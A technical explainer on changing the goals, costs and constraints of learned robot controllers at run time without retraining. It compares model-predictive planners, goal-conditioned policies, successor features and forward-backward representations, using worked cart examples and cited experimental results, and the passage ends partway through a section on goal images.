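# Changing a learned controller's goals, costs and constraints at planning time, and what it means for safety

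## What a planning controller is and which parts can be changed without retraining

A controller is the part of a machine that chooses its actions, such as how far a robot arm turns each joint or how hard a car brakes. In a learned controller, some or all of these choices depend on a neural network, whose numerical weights were fitted to data during training. Training takes time, data and computing power, and engineers can learn very little by inspecting the weights afterwards. It therefore matters whether a change of purpose, such as a new destination, a different balance between speed and energy use, or a region the machine must now avoid, requires retraining or only a new instruction.

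Some learned controllers combine a network that predicts the results of actions with a search procedure that looks for actions whose predicted results score well under a formula that a person supplies separately. *Re-targeting* means giving such a controller a new goal, cost function or constraint at run time without changing its learned weights. This is appealing for safety because people who find that a machine has the wrong objective can replace it immediately, but it is also dangerous because a mistaken or malicious replacement takes effect just as fast.

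### Policies and planners

The most common kind of learned controller is a *policy*, a trained function that maps the current state of the machine and its surroundings (positions, speeds and anything else that affects what happens next) directly to an action, the command for one time step. In reinforcement learning, a standard way to train a policy, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and adjusts the policy's weights so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The scoring formula shapes the weights during training but is not stored in the finished policy, so the policy has no separate goal that someone could find and overwrite. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the optimisation as amortised into the policy's parameters, meaning that training does the search in advance and each later decision takes one pass through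 the network.

A *planner* does its computing when it is used. At each step it considers many sequences of future actions, predicts with a model where each would lead, scores the predictions with a cost function (lower is better; a reward function is the same with the sign reversed), and picks the sequence with the lowest total cost. The cost function is an input to this search, like the latest sensor reading. Jeen (2024), in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, classifies methods by what they distil into their weights. Methods without a model distil future rewards into a policy or a value function (an estimate of the total reward to come), while methods that model many steps ahead distil future state transitions. These transitions do not depend on the goal. For example, a cup pushed off a table falls whether the aim was to clear the table or to save the cup.

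*Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), a survey, describes adaptability as inherent to planning but as requiring retraining in reinforcement learning, where a changed cost may call for a whole new set of training data. The survey presents this comparison as a simplification. Exceptions include policies and value functions that accept many objectives as inputs.

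### The planning problem

Planning with learned predictions requires a *world model*, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. If the machine observes its surroundings through a camera, an encoder first compresses each image into a vector of numbers, the *latent state*, and the model predicts the next vector instead of the next image. Zhu warns against confusing this vector with the true state of the world. The encoder builds it from observations, and a single observation often leaves out important things, such as an object hidden behind another.

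The number of future steps that the planner simulates is the *horizon*, H. A *constraint* is a condition that every acceptable plan must satisfy, such as a speed limit, whereas a saving on one cost can make up for a loss on another. In slightly simplified notation, the problem that Reiter and colleagues set out is

$$\min_{a_0,\ldots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{H-1} c(x_k,a_k) + V(x_H)$$

subject to

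$$x_0 = s, \qquad x_{k+1} = f(x_k,a_k), \qquad h(x_k,a_k) \ge 0.$$

Here *s* is the current state, *x*ₖ the predicted state *k* steps ahead, *a*ₖ the planned action at that step, *f* the world model, *c* the cost of one step and *h* the constraints. Another constraint may apply only to the final state. The last term of the sum, *V*, is the *terminal value*, an estimate of the cost beyond the horizon.

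In the simplest designs, only *f* is learned, and a person can rewrite *c* and *h* between decisions. A good terminal value *V* lets the planner use a shorter horizon, but designers usually learn it for one objective, and it becomes inaccurate when the objective changes. Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, point out that adding a value function to the sum removes the freedom to change the reward. Many designers set *V* to zero.

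Solving the problem yields a sequence of actions. *Model predictive control* (MPC) executes only the first action, or the first few, then observes the new state and solves the problem again from that state. Replanning limits the damage from wrong predictions, because each new observation replaces a predicted state with a measured one. It also lets a new objective take effect the next time the problem is solved, usually one time step later.

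### A cart with 27 plans

A cart starts at position 0 on a line. At each of three steps it can move by −1, 0 or +1, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible plans. In the world model, the new position is the old position plus the move. The cost is the sum of the squared distances to the goal *g* after each step. In the notation above, *c*(*x*, *a*) = (*x* + *a* − *g*)² and *V* is zero.

With the goal at 2, the planner predicts all 27 paths and scores them. The moves +1, +1, 0 take the cart to 1, 2 and 2, at a cost of 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. No plan has a lower cost, because the cart cannot reach 2 in one step. The next-best plans cost 2. One of them is +1, 0, +1, which keeps the cart at 1 for an extra step.

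If the goal changes from 2 to −1, the 27 plans and their predicted paths stay the same, and only the scores change. The plan that was best before now has a cost of 4 + 9 + 9 = 22. The best plan is now −1, 0, 0, which visits −1, −1, −1 at cost 0.

Finally, put the goal back at 2 and forbid all positions above 1. Five of the 27 plans break the rule at some step, the original winner among them, and the planner strikes them out. The best of the remaining 22 is +1, 0, 0. It visits 1, 1, 1 and costs 3: the cart drives to the edge of the permitted region and stays there. (A designer could have put a penalty on positions above 1 instead, and the outcome would then depend on the size of the penalty.)

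| Objective | Best moves | Positions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal at 2 | +1, +1, 0 | 1, 2, 2 | 1 |
| Goal at −1 | −1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, −1 | 0 |
| Goal at 2, nothing above 1 | +1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Nothing was retrained between these rows. A policy trained for the goal at 2 would move +1 from positions −1, 0 and 1, and stay put at 2. The right policy for the goal at −1 stays put at −1 and moves −1 from 0, 1 and 2. The two policies differ at all four positions, and the second can't be worked out from the first because the first doesn't record how a move changes the cart's position.

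### Searching when nobody can list the plans

A robot arm with continuous joint commands has infinitely many possible plans. The simplest way to search them, *random shooting*, draws a batch of action sequences at random and keeps the one with the best score. Honda (2025) notes in *Model Predictive Control via Probabilistic Inference* that the number of samples this method needs grows exponentially with the dimension of the control input. Practical planners therefore use the scores from one batch to decide where to draw the next.

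The *cross-entropy method* (CEM) does this as follows.

1. Draw many candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which has its own mean and spread for every action in the plan.
2. Run each candidate through the world model to predict its trajectory.
3. Compute the cost of each predicted trajectory. The objective enters the procedure here and nowhere else.
4. Keep the small fraction of candidates with the lowest costs and discard the rest.
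5. Refit the Gaussian, setting its mean and spread to those of the survivors.
6. Repeat from the first step a fixed number of times, then execute the first action of the final mean or of the best sequence.

*Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduces PlaNet, a planning agent that runs ten such rounds for every decision. Each round evaluates 1,000 candidate sequences over a horizon of 12 steps and keeps the best 100, so each decision requires 120,000 predicted transitions. When Hafner and colleagues replaced this repeated refinement with simply choosing the best of 1,000 sequences, performance was worse on all six of their simulated tasks. Before predicting outcomes, *Visual Foresight* (Ebert, Finn and colleagues, 2018) rejects any sample with an action outside an admissible range, so that the model only has to predict the effects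 of actions like those in its training data.

*Model predictive path integral control* (MPPI) replaces the cut between survivors and discards with a sliding weight. An early version appeared in *Model Predictive Path Integral Control using Covariance Variable Importance Sampling* (2015), and *Information Theoretic Model Predictive Control* (2017) applied the method to autonomous driving. The planner draws *K* sequences around its previous plan, predicts the cost *J*ₖ of each, and takes a weighted average of all of them as the new plan, with weights

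$$w_k = \frac{\exp(-J_k/\lambda)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp(-J_j/\lambda)}.$$

The temperature λ sets how sharply the weights favour low-cost sequences. Standard MPPI keeps the spread of the distribution fixed and makes one pass per decision, whereas CEM adjusts the spread over several passes.

The cart example shows the difference between CEM and MPPI if the cart can also move by fractions. Suppose the planner has sampled three plans for the goal at 2: (+1, +1, 0) with cost 1, (+1, 0, 0) with cost 3 and (0, 0, 0) with cost 12. CEM keeps the best two and moves its mean to their average, (1, 0.5, 0). MPPI with λ = 1 weights the three plans by about 0.88, 0.12 and almost nothing, which gives an average of (1, 0.88, 0). With λ = 10, the weights are more even, at roughly 0.46, 0.38 and 0.15, and the average is (0.85, 0.46, 0). Changing the goal to −1 changes the three costs to 22, 12 and 3, which reverses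 the ranking without requiring any new predictions.

Neither method needs the derivative of the cost, so a replacement cost can include jumps and yes-or-no tests that a gradient-based solver could not handle. Reiter and colleagues caution that MPPI's original derivation requires the action part of the cost to be quadratic, with weights tied to the sampling noise. Honda derives MPPI in a different way that allows a general cost function, but acknowledges that it comes without formal stability guarantees.

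When the goal changes, where the search starts matters more than which of the two methods is used. Honda shows that MPPI does worst when its samples cluster tightly around a centre far from the low-cost region. After a change of goal, the previous plan can be such a centre. PlaNet avoids the problem by discarding its old plan at every step and starting again from a mean of zero, but it then needs ten rounds of sampling.

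### How a world model gets its weights

The raw material is a log of what the machine observed and what it did. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) trains what it calls a reward-free latent world model, which means that the log holds observations and actions and no label that marks any outcome as good or bad. Training then repeats one exercise: take a moment from the log, predict what came next, compare the prediction with the record, and adjust the weights to shrink the squared error,

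$$L = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2,$$

where *z* is the latent state that the encoder computed from the actual next image and *ẑ* is the prediction. Sancaktar and colleagues, who work with measured positions and velocities instead of images, use the same kind of loss on the change from one state to the next.

An encoder trained for prediction in latent space could reduce the error to zero by turning every image into the same vector, which would make the model useless, as Zhu explains. Systems prevent this in several ways. PlaNet also trains its model to reconstruct the images, which is impossible from a constant vector. *LaLa-World* (Song, Gu and colleagues, 2026) takes an existing encoder trained on large image collections and freezes it. LeWorldModel, from earlier in 2026, pushes the latent vectors towards a Gaussian distribution so that they cannot all be the same.

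With such a model, a user can specify a goal with a picture. The encoder turns the picture into a latent vector *z*_g, and the cost of a plan is the squared distance between *z*_g and the model's predicted latent state at the end of the plan. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026), each vector consists of 256 patches of 1,280 numbers, the basic cost averages over all of them equally, and the goal picture affects the choice of plan only through this cost. *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) notes that CEM therefore selects among candidates by latent distance alone. If two outcomes that differ greatly to a person are close together in latent space, this distance gives the planner almost no basis for choosing between them.

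PlaNet partly fits this arrangement. Its predictions of the next latent state could be used for other tasks, but it also learns its reward function from labelled experience, and a new task would need a new reward function over the same latent states.

### From process control to latent world models

Re-targeting is older than machine learning. MPC grew out of industrial control problems with many variables and hard limits. According to Reiter and colleagues, its first aim was to hold a process at a setpoint, a target value that is not part of the model. Richalet and colleagues published their "model predictive heuristic control" for industrial processes in 1978, and Cutler and Ramaker followed with dynamic matrix control in 1980; *Analysis and tuning of a three-term DMC* (2023) cites both. *Application of Modified Multi Model Predictive Control Algorithm to Fluid Catalytic Cracking* (2014)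 described MPC as widely used in the process industries for two decades. Engineers derived these models from physics or plant measurements, and the models typically described quantities with names and units.

Planning with a model learned from camera images extended the same separation to robots whose surroundings nobody had described with equations. Ebert and colleagues let a robot push and grasp hundreds of objects without any reward, then trained a video-prediction model on the recordings. At test time, a user could set any of three interchangeable cost functions by clicking on a point of an object and its destination, supplying a goal image, or giving a few example images of success to train a classifier. The classifier needed a few training steps, but the video model did not change. On 16 tasks, ten of pushing and grasping and six of folding cloth, the model brought the chosen point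 close to its goal in 75% of trials, against 18.75% for a hand-written routine that grasped, lifted and carried. The routine was a weak baseline, so the margin is little evidence about planners in general. The use of one model for all 16 tasks is the stronger result. Target objects had to stay in view, tasks were of medium length at most, and the robot placed things less precisely than a person would. PlaNet, presented in 2019, searched over latent states instead of predicted images. It had no policy or value network, but came close to the best policy-learning methods of the time with about 200 times fewer episodes.

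The reward-free latent world models of 2025 and 2026 combine training without rewards, as in visual foresight, with search in latent space, as in PlaNet. Song and colleagues tested several of them with CEM under common planning settings on five simulated tasks, such as pushing a block into place or steering a point through a maze. DINO-WM and JEPA-WMs, which are built on frozen image encoders and trained separately for each domain, reached the goal in 62.3% and 64.6% of attempts on average. LaLa-World, a single predictor trained across domains, did best but still reached it in only 72.1%. TD-MPC2, which ordinarily learns from rewards, reached it in 17.7% when Song and colleagues trained it without them, which suggests that removing a model's reward is not enough to make it re-targetable.

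### What a new objective leaves in place

Re-targeting replaces the cost *c* and the constraints *h*. Everything that training produced stays as it was:

- *The data.* A new goal adds no experience. PlaNet gathered its training episodes by planning for the task at hand, and Hafner and colleagues found this necessary for three of their six tasks, where random actions did not yield adequate data. A log collected for one purpose may contain little that bears on another.
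- *The representation.* The encoder fixed in training what the latent state registers. If it discards the colour of a warning light, no cost or constraint computed from the latent state can depend on that colour.
- *The model's errors.* Jeen writes that learned simulators are only ever approximately correct and can be badly wrong outside their training data. Suppose a wall stands just to the left of the cart and the log contains no leftward move. With the goal at −1 the planner still chooses the moves −1, 0, 0 and predicts the positions −1, −1, −1 at a cost of 0, while the real cart stays at 0 and incurs a cost of 3. A new objective can also steer the search towards plans that score well only because the model is wrong about them, a failure known as model exploitation.

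## Choosing a controller that can take new objectives

People can give a controller new objectives only through the parts its designers left outside the learned weights. The designers therefore decide most of what can be changed later, usually before anyone knows what the new objective will be. Designs range from a planner whose whole cost function is a few lines of ordinary code to a policy that accepts only a destination. They also differ in how much computation each decision takes.

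### A world model with an external cost

The simplest planner, with a learned world model, a hand-written cost function and no terminal value, accepts the widest range of objectives. A user can add several goals together or turn a goal into something to avoid. Switching objectives takes no extra computation because the planner already replans at every step.

A learned controller's training data can still tie it to its old task, because an agent learning a task collects most of its experience while performing it well or nearly so. For this reason, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues deny in *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents* (2021) that users can change the reward of such a system at will. They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker that had to stand, walk or run. For each task, they trained models on data from several stages of a policy's learning. They then used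 every model on all three tasks, planning with the cross-entropy method (CEM) and no terminal value. The highest possible score was 1,000.

| Training data | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 897.8 | 853.5 | 394.6 |
| Walking | 931.3 | 869.0 | 503.6 |
| Running | 865.2 | 839.9 | 464.6 |
| None (the simulator itself as model) | 967.6 | 920.9 | 590.4 |

Most of the transfers reduced performance only slightly. The largest loss, about 15%, came when a model trained only on standing was used to plan running, because its training data included no fast movement, whereas running data includes upright postures. The model trained on walking did better at running than the model trained on running, though the results varied enough that this could be chance.

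These figures come from networks that predict a single next state, which Lutter and colleagues trained on predictions several steps long. They also tried networks that predict a probability distribution over the next state, trained one step at a time. When trained on data from walking, such a model scored 750.2 on walking, moderately below the 869.0 in the table. When trained on data from running, it scored only 328.1 on walking, compared with 839.9 for the single-state network. Someone who tests a model only on its original task can easily miss this kind of weakness.

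### Learned rewards and terminal values

Many planners use a learned terminal value to keep the horizon short, which also gives prediction errors fewer steps to grow. MuZero, a DeepMind system that learned Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, does this, as does TD-MPC2, which controls simulated robots by sampling action sequences much as MPPI does. Both also learn to predict the reward.

The reward predictor and the terminal value are specific to the training objective, and the latent state can be too. MuZero's training requires the latent state to support predictions of reward, value and good moves, but not to record anything else. *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels* (Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2022) points out that TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, also needs a task before its model can learn. An engineer can replace the reward predictor in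 such a system with a new formula, but the formula can use only the information in the latent state.

Overwriting the reward also leaves the terminal value out of date. For the best behaviour under a cost *c*, the value satisfies

$$V_c(x) = \min_a \left[\, c(x,a) + V_c(f(x,a)) \,\right].$$

*V* adds up the cost *c* over all future steps, on the assumption that the controller will choose the best actions for *c*. If an engineer replaces *c* in the planner's sum, the first *H* terms use the new cost, but *V* still adds up the old cost for the actions that were best under it.

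Suppose the cart from the previous section plans only one step ahead, with a terminal value that is exactly right for the goal at 2. The remaining cost is 0 from position 1, 1 from position 0 and 5 from position −1. Now the goal changes to −1 while the cart is at 0.

| Move | New cost of the step | Old terminal value | Total | Correct terminal value | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
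| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| +1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Staying put gives the lowest total with the old value. The same is true at the next step, so the cart never leaves 0, one move short of its new goal, even though every component works exactly as it did in training.

With a horizon of two steps, the cart does reach −1 and stays there. The best plan always ends with a move back towards the old goal, but MPC executes only the first action and then replans, so the cart never makes that last move. This depends on the size of the old terminal values. If they were five times larger, a horizon of two would again leave the cart at 0.

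The obvious remedy is to set *V* to zero and plan further ahead, but this takes more computation. For example, Rajeswar and colleagues' planner used a learned value, 512 sampled sequences and a horizon of 5 steps. When they planned without the learned value and policy, they raised the samples to 1,000 and the horizon to 15.

### Policies trained inside a world model

Dreamer, a family of agents from the group behind PlaNet, uses a world model during training to generate imagined trajectories. It improves a policy on them with the help of a value network, or *critic*, and the trained policy then acts without searching. If the objective changes, the world model is still usable, but Dreamer needs a new critic and usually a new policy. This takes a shorter round of training, so it isn't re-targeting in the strict sense.

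Rajeswar and colleagues measured which parts of DreamerV2 survive such a change, using a benchmark of twelve simulated tasks for a walker, a four-legged robot and a robot arm. The agent first spent up to 2 million video frames rewarded only for exploring, then had 100,000 frames to learn a task from that task's reward. Keeping the world model helped most. Keeping the critic was, in their words, "systematically worse" than learning a new one. Keeping the policy helped the four-legged robot a good deal but hurt the arm's performance. The arm received a reward only near its target, and exploration had taught it to move far from its starting position, and often far from the target.

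They therefore kept the model, always discarded the critic, and added planning. The agent reached 93.59% of the score of DreamerV2 agents trained on each task for 2 million frames. DreamerV2 trained for 100,000 frames without prior exploration reached 28.16%.

They also skipped the second stage and planned with the model learned during exploration, using a reward predictor trained on labelled exploration data. The results were generally weak, though better than those of DreamerV2 trained from scratch for 100,000 frames. The untuned planner did relatively worst on the tasks where further training changed the model's predictions most (a correlation of −0.62), so gaps in the exploration data were probably part of the cause.

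These experiments and the walker transfers are several years old. Since then, some researchers have trained world models without any reward, including the ones Song and colleagues compared. Others have built policies and value functions that accept the objective as an input, which Rajeswar and colleagues also recommended.

### Goal-conditioned policies

A *goal-conditioned policy* takes the current state and a goal state as inputs and returns an action. It can learn from a log without rewards because every recorded path is an example of how to reach the states along it. Each training step picks a state from the log and a later state on the same path as the goal, then uses the pair to update the policy or its value function. Changing the goal after training only requires changing the goal input, and each action still takes a single pass through the network.

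Everything else about the objective is fixed. The policy has no input for a region to avoid, a preference between speed and energy use, or two goals of unequal importance. In *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, though, Ollivier (2025) recommends this design over more general methods if every future task will consist of reaching a state.

HILP, short for Hilbert representations, accepts a somewhat wider range of instructions. It learns a latent space in which the distance between two states is proportional to the number of steps between them, then trains a policy to move in any given direction through that space. To reach a goal, the user gives the policy the direction from the current latent state to the goal's. For other rewards, the user can search for the direction whose built-in reward most closely matches the new one (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025, *A Unified Framework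 for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*).

*Zero-shot* methods perform a task that they receive only at run time, without training on it. Di Ventura and colleagues use a narrower definition that excludes planning, because a planner constructs behaviour that was not stored during training. Their strictest category contains methods whose response time does not grow with the number of stored behaviours.

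### Successor features

Some changes are adjustments of a balance. A delivery robot might need to value battery life more and speed less this week. *Successor features* suit this case. The designers choose a vector φ of *d* numbers that describes each step, such as the distance covered and the energy used, and assume that every reward of interest is a weighted sum of them, *r* = φ·*w*. Training then learns, for a policy π, the expected total of each feature from state *s* after action *a*:

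$$\psi^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \phi_t\right].$$

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes later steps count a little less. The expected total reward, which reinforcement learning calls *Q*, follows at once because the weights do not change from step to step and can move outside the sum:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, \phi_t\cdot w\right] = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w.$$

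A new objective is a new *w*, and evaluating π under it takes *d* multiplications. The features *x*², *x* and 1 cover every possible goal *g* on the cart's line, because −(*x* − *g*)² = −*x*² + 2*gx* − *g*². The weights are (−1, 4, −4) for a goal at 2 and (−1, −2, −1) for a goal at −1.

This formula evaluates an existing policy, but a new objective usually needs a different policy. One solution is to store several policies and take, in each state, the action with the highest *Q* under any of them. The combined policy is at least as good as each stored policy, but it can be far from optimal if none of them was trained for a similar *w*. Another solution is to give *w* to the network as an input and train it on many random values of *w*. One pass then gives the action for any *w*, provided the network has learned all of them well.

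The assumption *r* = φ·*w* causes more trouble. When no weights reproduce a new reward exactly, the usual procedure chooses those with the smallest average squared error over a sample of recorded steps. Write the true reward as *r* = φ·*w* + *e*, where *e* is the part that the features cannot express. Then

$$Q^{\pi}_r(s,a) = \psi^{\pi}(s,a)\cdot w + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t e_t\right],$$

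and the controller works with the first term alone. If *e* never exceeds ε in size, the missing sum is at most ε/(1 − γ) for any policy. Let π* be the best policy for the true reward *r* and π̂ the best for the fitted reward *r̂* = φ·*w*. Then

$$Q_r^{\pi^*} \le Q_{\hat r}^{\pi^*} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le Q_{\hat r}^{\hat\pi} + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma} \le Q_r^{\hat\pi} + \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

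The middle step holds because π̂ is the best policy for the fitted reward. When γ = 0.99, the loss can reach 200ε. Di Ventura and colleagues prove a similar bound with an extra term for errors in the learned ψ.

Suppose the cart can move among the five positions from −2 to 2, and the log covers them equally. A person keeps the goal at 2 but adds a penalty of 1.5 for standing there. The cart should now stop at 1, where each step costs 1 instead of 1.5. However, no combination of *x*², *x* and 1 equals 1.5 at one of the five positions and zero at the other four. The best fit spreads the penalty, giving about 1.33 at position 2 and 0.39 at position 1, with small bonuses at 0 and −1. Under the fitted reward, each step costs 1.39 at position 1 and 1.33 at position 2, so the cart drives to 2 and stays there. A planner that evaluated the penalty directly would have stopped at 1.

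The problem is worse when the hazard is rare in the log, because it then contributes little to the average error that the fit minimises. Successor features also provide no separate way to specify a constraint, so a forbidden region has to be expressed as a penalty of this kind.

Ollivier shows that some loss is unavoidable, because any method that summarises a reward in a fixed number of values must give some different rewards the same summary, and therefore the same behaviour. He also proves that, for given features, acting on the fitted reward is the best policy on average if future rewards are pure noise, independent from one state to the next. Real objectives are rarely like that, so the choice of features matters a lot. Designers often train the features first and ψ afterwards, with no guarantee that the two fit together. TD-JEPA, a 2026 method, trains both at once.

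### Forward-backward representations

*Forward-backward representations* do without features chosen beforehand. They start from the states that a policy will visit. Let *m*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) measure how much time, with later steps discounted, a policy will spend at *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, relative to how common *s*′ is in the data. Averaging over states *s*′ from the data gives

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,m(s,a,s')\, r(s')\,\right].$$

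Training approximates *m* by a product of two vectors, *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s*′), where *z* is a label that identifies the policy. Because *F* does not depend on *s*′, it can move outside the average:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)\cdot \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\,B(s')\,r(s')\,\right] = F(s,a,z)\cdot z.$$

The last step defines the label *z* as the average of *B*(*s*′)*r*(*s*′). During training, the programme draws many random values of *z* and, for each one, trains the policy to choose the action with the highest *F*·*z*. To re-target the controller, a user computes the new reward at a sample of recorded states, multiplies each reward by the corresponding *B*, and averages the results. Each action then again takes one pass through the policy network.

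With enough numbers in *z*, this can represent any reward on states exactly. Five numbers are enough for the cart's five positions, because *z* can list the reward at each one. A robot with a camera has far more possible states than *z* has numbers, and the problem of the previous section returns in a new form. If the average of *B* times one part of the reward is zero, that part has no influence on *z*, and the controller behaves as if it did not exist. Di Ventura and colleagues attribute the resulting loss to the imperfect factorisation of *m* and not to the reward, but they note that the two are closely related. On a grid of 104 positions, where they could calculate every error exactly, the methods they compared had similar total errors from different sources.

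Even in theory, the method cannot handle some objectives. Its derivation assumes that each visit to a state earns a fixed reward, so it does not cover an instruction such as "spend equal time everywhere". *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such objectives by training policies that act with some randomness and searching among their labels at run time. The extension loses some of the speed that made the original method attractive.

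Trained networks also fail to match the theory. The quantity *m* measures time spent, so it cannot be negative, but Zheng, Teyssier and colleagues (2025) found many negative values, and others that were absurdly large, when they inspected trained models in *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*. Using larger versions of the same networks did not help. The researchers attribute part of the error to actions missing from the data, which training can badly overvalue.

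Jeen demonstrates this with a maze log from which he removed every leftward move. The standard method overvalued the missing moves and reached neither of two goals. A version that lowers the estimated value of actions absent from the data reached both. He also found that noisy observations can make the system compute the wrong *z* and so carry out the wrong task. Noise can't change the task of a planner with an explicit cost formula, though it can give the planner a wrong estimate of its position.

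### A comparison on the same data

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, trained a planner and five policy-based methods on the same logs, which contained no rewards. They built 23 datasets that differed in size, quality and coverage. The planner, PLDM, predicts latent states with a world model and uses MPPI to search for actions that minimize an external cost, the distance between those states and the goal's latent state. The policy-based methods were HILP and four goal-conditioned methods. The comparison did not include successor features or forward-backward representations.

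In the main test, the controller sees two rooms from above and has to move a dot from one to the other through a single door. The first column below gives success rates after training on 3 million steps of varied, purposeful movement. For the second column, Sobal and colleagues used the same number of steps, but each training path stayed within one room.

| Method | Type | Good data | No path through the door |
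|---|---|---|---|
| HILP | direction-conditioned policy | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | goal-conditioned, with intermediate goals | 96.4% | 26.3% |
| GCIQL | goal-conditioned | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | goal-conditioned | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC | goal-conditioned, by imitation | 86.0% | 8.4% |
| PLDM | planner with external cost | 79.6% | 34.4% |

The planner, PLDM, ranked last when the data was good. Sobal and colleagues suggest that skilled trajectories contain information about how to act that a policy can learn but a dynamics model cannot. The planner's cost function may also have contributed, because PLDM has no terminal value to guide it towards a distant door, and the longest routes take around 90 steps.

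Without door crossings in the training data, the goal-conditioned methods never practised reaching the other room, because they pick their training goals from the same path as the starting state. The planner did somewhat better but still failed about two times in three. HILP's performance did not drop, presumably because its latent space joined the rooms correctly and its policy needed only a direction to follow. So a planner is not necessarily the best choice for combining separate pieces of experience.

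PLDM did better when data was scarce or poor. It succeeded almost half the time with only a few thousand training steps, while HILP needed far more. With logs of entirely random movement, both methods did better than the goal-conditioned ones.

In the most direct test of re-targeting, Sobal and colleagues had the models trained on the good data avoid a pursuer for 100 steps, with no further training. For PLDM, they replaced the goal with the pursuer's position and reversed the sign of the cost. For HILP, they reversed the direction. They left out the goal-conditioned policies, which by definition cannot avoid a state. PLDM escaped more often than HILP and kept a greater distance from the pursuer, even though HILP had been perfect at reaching goals.

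The planner, PLDM, had its clearest advantage in unfamiliar mazes. The methods trained on a million random steps from 5, 10, 20 or 40 layouts and were then tested on reaching goals in new ones. Only PLDM succeeded reliably, even when trained on just five layouts. All six methods had solved at least 97% of trials in a single fixed maze, so the difficulty came from the new layouts. A planner can use its model to test which moves the visible walls would block, whereas a policy has to produce a suitable action directly. This matters for re-targeting because people often change a machine's goal when its surroundings have changed too.

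The planner's disadvantage was that it ran about 100 times slower. An episode of 200 steps took 13.44 seconds with PLDM and 0.12 seconds with GCIQL, which has the same policy architecture as HILP. That is roughly 67 milliseconds per decision compared with 0.6. Fifteen decisions a second may be enough for a slow mobile robot, but a machine that balances on two legs may need many more. Sobal and colleagues mention that engineers can train a fast policy to imitate the planner, although a policy that imitates it for one objective can no longer take new ones.

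The experiments all used simple simulated navigation with a moving point, and Sobal and colleagues acknowledge that the results may not carry over to physical robots. The ranking on good data probably depends on details of the planner, such as its cost function. A goal-conditioned policy can't be told to avoid something regardless of those details, because it has no input for specifying what to avoid.

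### Matching the design to the expected change

The choice depends on how much the designers can foresee. If they know that only destinations will change, a planner wastes computation and may well perform worse. If they cannot predict what people will want the machine to do in a year, an external cost function is the safest option, as long as the hardware can search fast enough and the logged data cover more than the first task. Diffusion planners, which generate whole trajectories at once, and safety filters that accept a constraint as an input also let designers leave part of the objective to be set later.

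| Expected change | Suitable design | What the change costs | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| New destinations in familiar surroundings, with plenty of good data | Goal-conditioned policy or HILP | A new input; one network pass per action | Goal-conditioned policies cannot avoid states or trade off aims |
| A new balance between known quantities, such as speed and energy | Successor features | New weights; one pass per action, or one per stored policy | Anything outside the features is served only approximately |
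| Varied rewards that a user can compute at recorded states, with a fast response | Forward-backward representation | One average over a sample; one pass per action | Finite task vector; errors on actions missing from the data |
| Avoidance, sudden penalties, new constraints or formulas that nobody foresaw | World model with an external cost and no terminal value | No training; a search at every step, about 100 times slower than a policy in Sobal and colleagues' test | The data and the latent state must cover what the new objective needs |
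| New goals together with a new layout | World model with an external cost | The same | Evidence mainly from simple simulated mazes |
| Rare changes, with time to retrain and a need for high performance | Planner with a learned value, or a policy trained inside a world model | A new critic and often a new policy; 100,000 frames per task in Rajeswar and colleagues' tests | The old value is wrong until retraining finishes |

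## Writing the new goal or cost function

A planner with an external cost accepts almost any objective, but someone has to put it into a form a computer can score. A person can write a formula over physical quantities, supply a picture of the desired result, train a small network to do the scoring, or describe the task in a sentence and let a language model write the formula. The methods require different inputs from the user and fail in different ways.

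### Formulas over measured quantities

Engineers usually write a cost as a weighted sum of simple terms. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, use a form that, written as a cost, is

$$c(x,a) = \sum_i w_i \, n_i\big(r_i(x,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each *r*ᵢ is the gap between a quantity and its target ψᵢ, for example between a robot's body height and the height the user wants. The function *n*ᵢ turns the gap into a non-negative penalty, and the weight *w*ᵢ sets how much the penalty counts. To re-target the controller, a person changes a target or a weight, or adds a term. A colleague can read the formula and see what it favours.

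The cost formula takes numbers as inputs, and a simulator provides them directly. On a real robot arm, Yu and colleagues had to run an object detector on the camera images and fit a box around each object before the cost could use the object's position. Latent world models pose the same difficulty because no number in the latent state is labelled as, for example, "distance to the edge of the table". An engineer can train another network to read such a quantity out of the latent state, but this requires labelled examples and works only if the encoder kept the information.

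### Goal images

A goal picture, compared with the predicted outcome in latent space, makes named quantities unnecessary.

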